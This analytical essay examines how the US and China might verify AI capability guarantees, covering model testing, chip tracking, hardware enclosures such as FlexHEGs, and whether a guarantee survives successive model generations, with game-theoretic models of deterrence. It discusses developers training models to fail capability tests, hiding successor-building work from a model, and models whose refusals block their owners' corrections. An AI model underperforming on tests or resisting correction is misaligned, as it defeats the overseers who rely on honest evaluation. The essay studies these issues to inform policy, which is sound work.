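*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, because states believe the openness needed to demonstrate compliance will make them less secure. It calls this tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines.

Arms controllers have sometimes found a measurement that reveals enough to check compliance and no more. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the pattern of neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that such methods rely on physical measurements that trained experts on either side can validate,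 and that AI has no equivalent yet.

Testing an AI model can reveal secrets through both the model's output and the testers' methods. If Chinese inspectors watched an American model attempt a difficult attack, they might learn from the parts it got right. They would also want to see the prompts, tools and training methods, to judge whether the testers had drawn out the model's best performance, and some of these would help China build better models. A full demonstration that the model cannot carry out the attack could therefore spread much of the capability that the guarantee is meant to keep out of use.

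China would have secrets to protect too. The most relevant test of whether an American model can find Chinese submarines would use recordings of those submarines, which the American navy would like to have. China also can't show the Americans the questions in advance, because they could then train the model to fail them. But if the questions stay secret, the Americans can't be sure that the test program isn't searching their model for something else.

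Releasing only a pass or a fail for each test limits what a rival learns about the model, but a rival that could choose a thousand tests and see each result would still learn a great deal about the model's strengths. A single overall verdict would reveal much less, but it would leave the rival unable to investigate when it had doubts.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that these difficulties make one another worse. Inspections that give more assurance also expose more secrets, so protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them infer things they were not supposed to learn. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use the remaining doubt to demand more inspections.

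The article's historical case is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical calculations. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests. China would face the same kind of judgement about an American model with, say, a 1% chance of having a forbidden skill.

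### Looking for hidden systems

Training and running a large model takes specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They would also monitor chip factories to count every new chip.

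Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. This makes tracking chips practical in principle, but it gives China limited reassurance because most of these companies are in countries friendly to the United States, the state China would be checking. Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis doesn't cover how either country would verify the other's enforcement.

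Chips already in use are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace all but roughly a million of the remaining 4.5 million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the 20.2 million chips to specific facilities, though it looked only for large ones.

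Bigger data centres are easier to find. One with 10,000 chips of the H100 type, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Satellite images reliably reveal such sites. The cooling units of a 1,000-chip site resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-chip site fits into a 12-metre container. These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that the 10,000-chip limit rests on one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

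Even a small hidden site could undermine a capability guarantee. In the experiments on filtered protein models, restoring a missing subject took less than 0.5 per cent of the original training. If that share held for a model that took 100,000 chips 90 days to train, restoring the subject would take 1,000 chips about 45 days, at a site that would be very hard to spot from the air. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to oversee the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a violation this small might go undetected.

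But the secret site would need a copy of the weights. If the weights could never leave the monitored data centres, a cheating state would have to train a new model from scratch, which is much harder to conceal. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to lock the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. But weights are a file that can be copied, and the government that promised not to copy them would have the best opportunity to do so.

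### Six layers of evidence

No single method is good enough, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ones. In theory, a full version of each could verify compliance alone, and a state would have to defeat all six to cheat.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | A rival may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
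| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | The analysis has unsolved technical problems and probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
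| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| Intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Whistleblowers and spies can reveal things that no device would detect, such as a plan to train a second model. Suppose each person who knows of a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% if 200 people know but only 18% if 20 know, so small projects are again the hardest to catch. An American engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a secret military model would normally risk prosecution, so the United States would have to make such reports legal and protect the people who make them.

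The methods that need the least new technology can be used soonest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Baker and colleagues say that the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They also say that a state could probably circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until research has advanced substantially.

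The other estimates are similar. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed still needed years of research, though greater physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special hardware in the data centres and a shared data centre, checked by both sides, where confidential tests could run. They expected verification of AI inside weapons such as drones to remain limited even after those five years.

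These estimates cover checking which models, data and code a state used, and running tests on them. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide whether the agreed tests address the danger.

### A device that could act as the inspector

Inspection would be much easier if both states trusted a third party with their secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware for this role. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can inspect the data, encrypt it and sign statements about it with a secret key.

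If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key, so it can no longer sign anything. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Processors in many devices can combine their records into one statement, for example that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or how the developer trained it.

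A FlexHEG can verify what a chip has done by signing true statements about it, leaving the other state to decide how to respond. It can instead enforce rules by preventing the chip from breaking them. For instance, it could run capability tests during training and stop the training if the model scored above a limit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) takes enforcement further with a design that builds thousands of small security blocks into an AI chip, each meant to help switch the chip off when it lacks permission to run.

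Enforcement matters more here than in most arms control. Verification usually works by deterrence, because states expect to be punished if they are caught. But if a violation gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could punish it, and China would detect it too late. A chip that blocks training of the prohibited model doesn't depend on anyone's power to retaliate. Someone still has to set the chip's rules, and Petrie and colleagues suggest options ranging from its owner to a group of states. China would gain little if the American government could change the rules alone. If changes needed China's agreement, China would have a veto over how American data centres worked. China's scepticism about Western verification technology goes back to a 2025 dispute over American lawmakers' suggestion of tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S.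 Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

Petrie and colleagues write that a state could use FlexHEGs to show that its systems don't threaten others because they "lack particular capabilities". They warn that it would be difficult to list every worrying capability in advance, and that nobody knows how to make the tests robust against a developer who trains a model to do badly on them. FlexHEGs might show that no such training took place, but doing this without exposing the developer's secrets would also be very hard.

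The tests would also have to be automatic, because they would run on a processor in a sealed box. The processor could run and score a hacking exercise, but a realistic test of persuasion needs volunteers, and a realistic test of inventing weapons needs experts to judge the results.

A FlexHEG might do better at verifying how a developer made the model. Both states could agree on a filter for training documents, and the devices could confirm that the developer trained only on documents that passed it, without showing those documents to anyone. This would help rule out skill at finding submarines, but not skill at hacking.

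China would also have to trust the devices, many of which American companies would design. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards. One remedy is to design the device jointly and make each side justify every choice. Another is to give every device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. One bloc's enclosure could also be placed inside the other's.

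Inspectors would then examine a random sample of finished devices. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors took apart one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. A state would need many compromised devices to train a forbidden model, but Aarne and Petrie note that extracting an existing model's weights might require only one. Sampling at this rate would almost certainly miss a single device.

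### Readiness and trials in 2026

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the FlexHEG is feasible, although early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. In 2025 they thought the technology might still take "several years" to develop, according to Patell and Guest. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version states could add to existing chips would take less than two years to design and test. Covering existing chips matters because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, the full mechanism would mainly go into new chips, and older ones would run for years with few or no guarantees.

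No full FlexHEG seems to be in public trials, but two companies are testing simpler systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot that combines recomputation with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes both failures and successes. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and a rack is tiny compared with the data centres that a treaty would have to cover. Free Times also points out that neither method can detect secret training elsewhere.

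The trials are still an advance on paper designs, and Lucid's arrangement is good because a rival would have no reason to rely on a device that only its makers had attacked. Interest in verification has grown with the debate about slowing AI down. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues urged the American government to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

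### Can arms control work for AI at all?

Some analysts think that the whole effort is misconceived. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. Within a single day, they point out, one model can switch from legal work to phishing to designing proteins "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are not open to inspection or limits. They also expect China to cheat while the United States obeys the rules, and would rather deny China the chips and tools it needs. (A closing note discloses that Claude largely wrote the section containing the category-error argument, after a conversation with one of the authors.)

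The point about inventory is correct, and it means that any agreement to regulate how people use a capable model from hour to hour would fail. A capability guarantee partly solves this problem. If the model can't plan a phishing campaign, inspectors don't need to know whether its operator asked for one. This works only as far as developers can separate the harmful skill from the useful ones, which they may be able to do for some areas of biology but probably not for hacking.

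Their claim that inspection is impossible goes too far. The export controls they favour also depend on knowing where chips go, and they call hardware the most visible chokepoint. They would reply that denying chips to China doesn't require its cooperation. They also describe how restricted chips and cloud services still reach Chinese buyers, which suggests that chip accounting would be incomplete.

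Dodge and Hochberg's argument about cheating applies less directly here, because they have in mind a treaty that binds both countries, whereas in this case the United States makes the promise and China checks it. If they are right that American institutions make it hard for the government to break its agreements, China has a reason to believe the promise. Their objection that arms control teaches an unscrupulous rival about the systems it covers is more serious, because nearly all the inspections would happen in American data centres.

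Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Fujimoto and Benz accept that arms control is unprepared for AI and conclude that researchers should help build the missing methods. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could allow the two countries to cooperate more on risks that cross borders.

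*Proving the Negative* takes a middle position and considers an agreement under which each country would declare its large training runs and let the other monitor them. This would not limit what either side's AI could do, but it would reduce the chance of an unpleasant surprise. Both sides could also tolerate more doubt about each other's capabilities, because less would depend on resolving it. The article adds that a country expecting its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join. A rival would most want to check the guarantee of such a country.

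So far the two governments have agreed to much less. After their summit in September, they planned a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since they include no means of verification or enforcement.

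## Would the guarantee survive later versions of the system?

An inspection covers one set of weights, and developers replace their models several times a year. Even if China were satisfied that an American model could not break into a military network, that model would soon be replaced, possibly by one it had helped to build. A system that meets the guarantee may help to develop one that doesn't, which Patell and Guest call the succession problem.

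A model can help build a successor that has a capability it lacks itself. Writing training code, running experiments, making practice exercises and working out why a run has failed don't require knowing how to attack a network. A model trained on filtered biology could write the software to train another on unfiltered biology, as long as its operator had the documents. If hacking skill grows out of programming skill, a model that makes its successor a better programmer may also make it a better hacker, without anyone intending this.

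### A chain of refusals

Patell and Guest suggest extending the guarantee to cover building models. System n would help to build system n+1 only if n+1 will carry the same guarantee, including this rule about successors. If n+1 lacked the dangerous capability but would help to build any system, the guarantee would not extend to n+2.

Under the rule, system n is able to help build a dangerous successor but refuses to. This turns the capability guarantee into a propensity guarantee, which is weak against anyone who holds the weights. A state could avoid this only by making system n unable to do AI research at all, which would probably require making it bad at programming and running experiments.

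For the chain to hold, four things have to be true at every link:

- System n recognises that it is helping to build a successor.
- It can tell whether the successor will carry the guarantee.
- It refuses if the successor won't, whatever its operator does to change its mind.
- The state has no other way to build the successor, such as using an older model or human engineers alone.

Recognising a successor is hard. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that there is no rigorous and practical definition of an AI system's "descendants". People might recognise a descendant when they see one, but a capable system could find ways of producing new systems that they would not recognise. An operator could also hide from a model that it is helping to build a successor, by splitting the work into many small requests, each for a bug fix or a faster way to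 load data.

Judging the successor is difficult too, because it doesn't exist when the work begins, so system n would have to rely on the training plan and the data. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) shows that if a description of a lineage and the decision to be made both treat two descendants of one system as interchangeable, every test based on that description must give both the same status. So if the training records of a safe successor and an unsafe one look alike, no rule that uses only those records can approve one and reject the other. This could happen in practice, since Zhao and colleagues found that small models trained on the same mixture of data sometimes differed in whether they learned a skill. System n would have to test the finished successor, which raises all the difficulties of proving that a capability is absent.

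### How the risk accumulates

If each generation of the system keeps the guarantee with probability p, independently of the others, then all of the first n generations keep it with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 10, this is about 0.60.

| Chance that each generation keeps the guarantee | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
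| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

For a rival to be 95% sure that the guarantee would survive ten generations of the system, the chance of it surviving each one would have to be about 99.5%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the chance of surviving a generation, and the assumption that generations are independent leaves out several complications.

If a guarantee has a 95% chance of holding in each generation, and each generation is independent of the others, it survives ten generations with probability 0.60. The independence assumption makes this result too pessimistic. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. If ten generations use the same data filter, it may work for all of them or fail for all of them. In the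 extreme case, if the shared filter has a 95% chance of working every time, the guarantee survives all ten generations with probability 0.95.

But p may also fall as models improve, because stronger models seem better at reconstructing what a filter removed. If p starts at 0.95 and drops by five percentage points with each generation, the chance that all ten generations keep the guarantee is about 3%.

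Developers also choose among candidate models, which makes the guarantee less likely to survive. Suppose a company trains five versions of each new model and keeps the one with the best scores. Each version independently has a 95% chance of keeping the guarantee, but any version that loses it scores best because its capabilities are no longer restricted. The guarantee then survives a generation only if all five versions keep it, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Over ten generations, the probability falls to 8%.

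*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) studies selection of this kind in a tree of programs that design their own successors. Without further assumptions, fitness in the model need not rise, since a program could keep producing worse descendants. Fitness converges to the highest reachable level under added conditions, including, roughly, that every program has some chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. If developers gave more computing power to models without the guarantee because they were more useful, those models would be fitter, and selection would work against the guarantee.

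A state acting in good faith could notice a failure and go back to the last model that passed, which would limit the damage from an accident. But this would do little to protect a rival if the failed model had already given the state a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

### How short the generations may become

Ten generations would take a decade at one per year, but about 14 months at one every six weeks. Anthropic's pace is closer to the second figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. These may not all count as generations for this purpose, because a model made by further training an earlier one would inherit that model's filtered data, whereas a model trained from scratch would need a new filtering run.

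AI systems already do much of the work of developing AI, according to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own measurements. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic added that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it had measured. OpenAI said the same month that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

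The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic provided. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment themselves.

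There are reasons to discount the estimate. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff told Anthropic in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump at Mythos, though he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post). In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude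 writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck inside the company.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. On 9 November, the company said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold, though the company was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing from the next day in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones.

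Even a modest acceleration in AI development matters, because each model must be checked before it helps to build the next. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that every faster generation leaves less time for this check. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Even METR's ordinary tests take a week or more per model, and a guarantee between states would require far more time.

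### Two objections to a permanent lock

Patell and Guest expect the chain to be extremely hard to build, because developers can't yet steer one model reliably, let alone a long series of them. They also give two reasons why success might be undesirable.

The first is that people need to be able to correct AI systems. Researchers often treat the ability to change a system's goals as a prerequisite for preventing accidents, but the chain is designed to suppress that ability. Imagine that a developer finds its model refusing harmless cancer research because it mistakes the work for weapons research. Fixing this requires a new version with a narrower rule, but the old version refuses to help because it treats a narrower rule as a weaker guarantee. The model may be unable to distinguish an honest repair from a government's attempt to escape its promise.

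How serious this is depends on whether a refusal can block a repair. If the model only declines to help, the engineers can make the repair themselves and keep control. But they could remove the guarantee in the same way, so the rival gains little. The rival gets strong protection only if the model, or the hardware around it, can stop its owners from replacing it, and then the owners can't correct other mistakes either. I don't see a way to protect the rival fully without also preventing those corrections. A missing capability in a single model doesn't create the same conflict, since a lack of virology knowledge, for example, doesn't stop the owners from retraining the model on something else.

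The second objection is that the same technique could lock in other principles. A method that made all future systems respect state sovereignty could also make them loyal to one party or one president, or preserve a rule that seemed wise in 2026 but turned out badly. Patell and Guest call such a method "ripe for misuse".

A guarantee that lasts across generations of AI systems ought to worry the rival as well. A decisive strategic advantage might end if the people who hold it, or the AI systems they depend on, changed course. A state that learned to keep its systems' behaviour the same from one generation to the next would make such a change less likely. The tool it developed to reassure its rivals could therefore help make their subjection permanent.

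### Promises that don't have to last forever

A guarantee could last for a fixed period instead of permanently, which may be enough for a rival that expects to catch up. For assets that the United States might place with a third party, Patell and Guest suggest setting the return date a certain period after the country reaches some threshold in AI development. The rival could use that time to negotiate or to advance its own AI, and a few years might be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that the American lead over China is nowhere near "many years", although a lead that compounds could grow during the guarantee.

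A fixed period covers more generations as development speeds up. If a guarantee has a 95% chance of surviving each generation (p = 0.95), its chance of lasting two years is 90% when generations last a year, but only about 42% when they last six weeks. The end date is also dangerous, because a rival that is still behind as it approaches has the same motive for preventive war that it had at the start, and a state that intends to overpower that rival only has to wait for the guarantee to expire.

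Inspectors could also renew the guarantee at each generation by testing each new model before it could help with AI research. Two companies have recently proposed something similar, though their aim is to keep people in control of AI. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, with limits that can change as safety methods improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

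Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations would take AI from the start of rapid self-improvement to a critical level. Over six generations, 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and 90-day waits to about 18 months.

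For a guarantee between states, the wait would be useful mainly because it allows time for inspection. If inspectors caught four out of five failures, and the developer repaired each one before using the model, the chance of an undetected failure would fall from 5% to 1% per generation. The guarantee would then have about a 90% chance of lasting ten generations. The developer could also correct the model between inspections.

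The United States could always decline to renew the guarantee, so the renewal process gives the rival only a warning. That warning is useful, but it could be dangerous if it comes late. A government that learns of a refusal two weeks before the new model starts building its successor may feel that it has to attack at once. Longer waits would reduce that pressure, even if testing did not require them.

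Rules could instead bind developers, through a law against training models with certain capabilities. Such a law wouldn't have to carry over from one model to the next, and it would leave engineers free to correct their systems. Company promises are a poor substitute. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check its 14-day rule, and that the company decides which work falls under the exemption for safety research. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among developers and doesn't name a verifier or a penalty. Amodei, by contrast, would let public agencies or licensed third parties block training or deployment.

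A rival would gain something from such a law even if it didn't trust the government that passed it, because repealing a law takes time and usually happens in public. Breaking it in secret requires the cooperation of engineers, any of whom might talk. But the government making the promise would also enforce the law, and it could exempt its own military programmes.

Patell and Guest mention a more drastic way to enforce such a rule, an automatic mechanism that could lock or destroy important American assets, such as existing AI systems, if it detected the United States building new systems outside the agreed limits. They call this much more speculative, and it would depend on detecting secret training. They add that the cost of building a separate line of systems would be some deterrent. But that cost is likely to fall as AI takes over more of the work, and so is the number of engineers who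 would have to keep the secret.

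## How strong must the guarantee be, and what are the alternatives?

A rival could never be certain that a capability guarantee would work, because tests miss things, inspectors can't look everywhere, and a later model may have the capabilities that were ruled out. The guarantee can still be useful if it makes waiting look better than fighting, because a government deciding whether to go to war over American AI has to weigh the dangers of each.

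### The promise as a game

Patell and Guest study this choice with a standard model from international relations. It has two players, a leader in AI and a rival. The leader is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from trampling the rival, or aggressive, in which case it gains V_D. Only the leader knows which it is. The game has three moves:

- The leader makes a promise that will cost it m if it breaks its word.
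- The rival sees the promise and decides whether to attack. A preventive war costs each side c and ends the game.
- If the rival holds back, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and chooses whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c.

If the rival holds back and the leader keeps its word, both score zero.

An aggressive leader that breaks its promise ends up with V_D − m, where m is the penalty, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least V_D. When the penalty is that large, both kinds of leader make the promise and keep it, so the rival has no reason to attack even though it still doesn't know which kind it faces.

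Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Penalties can also become less effective over time, because a sum that is enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer.

The leader might try to prove its good faith by paying something up front. This often works for threats. Mobilising troops is expensive, so a state that does it probably means to fight. Patell and Guest show that it doesn't work for promises of restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader would lose 20 in a war and that an aggressive leader would gain 50 from trampling the rival. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50. Any payment large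 enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so paying can't show the rival that the leader is restrained. The payment also doesn't change what the leader will want to do later.

A capability guarantee doesn't need a penalty. If the leader's AI systems can't do what trampling requires, even an aggressive leader can't trample, however much it would gain.

This holds only while the leader can't restore the capability. If retraining would restore it for a few million dollars, then m in the game is a few million dollars, which wouldn't deter any state from trying to dominate the world. The guarantee could then help only by delaying the leader. Retraining a large model could take weeks, and the leader would have no DSA until it finished. A guarantee that is cheap to undo can therefore give a rival early warning and time to act, but only if the rival can detect the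 retraining.

### How much doubt a rival can tolerate

Patell and Guest also consider a restrained leader that may turn aggressive before it acquires its DSA. If the probability of this is p, a rival that waits can expect to lose p × V_B, while a rival that fights loses c. It therefore waits only if

p × V_B ≤ c

This assumes that a leader who turns aggressive will break the promise. That holds only if the new leader values domination at more than the penalty m, since a penalty of at least V_D was supposed to deter aggressive leaders too.

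Patell and Guest point out that a real rival would be unsure whether a DSA is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use the advantage to trample. Their model leaves out these doubts, but the same inequality can include them if p becomes the product of the three probabilities the rival assigns. The numbers that follow are only illustrative.

Let V_B be 100 and c be 20. Suppose the rival thinks that a DSA is 80% likely to be possible, that the United States is 80% likely to get one if it is possible, and that the United States is 50% likely to use it if it gets one. Then p is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. The rival expects to lose 32 by waiting and 20 by fighting, so it attacks.

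Now suppose the United States offers a guarantee, and the rival believes that it will work with probability q. The rival waits if

(1 − q) × p × V_B ≤ c

which gives q ≥ 1 − 20/32 = 0.375. A guarantee that the rival expects to fail more often than not would be enough to prevent the war.

| Rival's estimate of the chance of being trampled (p) | Assurance needed if war costs 5 | If war costs 20 | If war costs 50 |
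|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | None | None |
| 0.32 | 84% | 37.5% | None |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | None |
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 50% |

The game also assumes that an attack always stops the leader, which overstates the rival's incentive to attack. If an attack would succeed only half the time, the rival in the example would give up 20 to reduce its expected loss by 16, so it would do better to wait, even without a guarantee.

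Partial assurance fails in several situations. The rival may have an option that would harm it less than war, such as covert sabotage. The column for a cost of 5 shows how much stronger the guarantee would have to be in that case. The rival's rulers may also value their survival almost without limit. If V_B were 1,000, the guarantee would need a 94% chance of working. If the rulers would accept any war to avoid even the smallest risk of losing power, no partial assurance would be enough.

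The leader most likely to trample its rival is also the most likely to cheat. Suppose the rival thinks the guarantee has a 90% chance of working if the leader is restrained but only a 20% chance if it is aggressive. If the rival considers both types equally likely, the average is 55%, above the 37.5% needed. But a restrained leader wouldn't trample anyone, so only the 20% counts. The rival's expected loss is 0.8 × 32 = 25.6, and it attacks. Evidence that shows only that an honest leader would succeed in removing a capability therefore does little to prevent war, because the rival needs evidence that would hold up against a leader trying to deceive it.

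The offer itself could cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that special rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons are on the way, though they expect the benefits to outweigh this risk. If the offer convinced the rival that a DSA was certainly possible, p would rise to 0.4 and the guarantee would have to work half the time.

Confidence will also decline as new models replace the ones that inspectors checked. If a guarantee starts out certain and has a 95% chance of surviving each generation, confidence in it stays above 37.5% for 19 generations. That takes 19 years at one generation a year, but little more than two years at one every six weeks.

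### Refusals, shields and escrow

A state could try to reassure its rivals without removing any capability from its AI systems.

| Approach | What it asks of the leader | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals written into AI systems | Train AI to refuse to help trample another country | Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals |
| Active shields | Rely on weapons that can't strike first | The owner may deceive the weapons or build others |
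| Escrow | Put valuable assets in foreign hands | Domination may be worth more than the assets |
| Balance of power | Limit or share its lead | Better algorithms can upset the balance |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Leave its data centres vulnerable | The threat may fail, or lead to a wider war |
| No superintelligence | Forgo the most powerful AI, as its rivals also do | A state may think that winning alone is worth the risk |

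The easiest approach uses the model specification, a document that describes how a developer intends a model to behave and guides the model's training. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents, in line with promises the United States has already made in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué. The models could still help with virology, metallurgy and computer security, and would refuse only when someone asked for help overpowering another country.

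This would be a propensity guarantee, and a government with the weights could train the refusals away. Patell and Guest think the rules would still be a useful signal, especially if the government had to monitor any model without the rules, restrict access to it, and make any changes to the specification through a public process. In the game, each of these procedures adds a little to m.

Congress could go further by requiring presidents to consult it before using force, but Patell and Guest show that such a law could easily miss a first strike by AI-directed weapons. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An AI-directed strike might involve no soldiers and finish within a day.

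Active shields, an idea from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1987), restrict weapons instead of the AI that helped to design them. A missile that can fire only in response to an attack can't disarm a rival by surprise. This has an advantage over a capability guarantee because it doesn't restrict research. If an alloy that AI designed for power stations ended up in a missile, that would matter less as long as the missile couldn't strike first.

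However, the weapon has to detect whether an attack has happened. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide one to keep it locked. In negotiations, each side would also favour trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. Patell and Guest think that limits on location might be easier to agree, since a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to detect its own location. The rival would still have to check that most of the arsenal had such limits and that no factory was building replacements without them. Shields would do little about cyberattacks, because programmers can copy attack software and leave out the lock.

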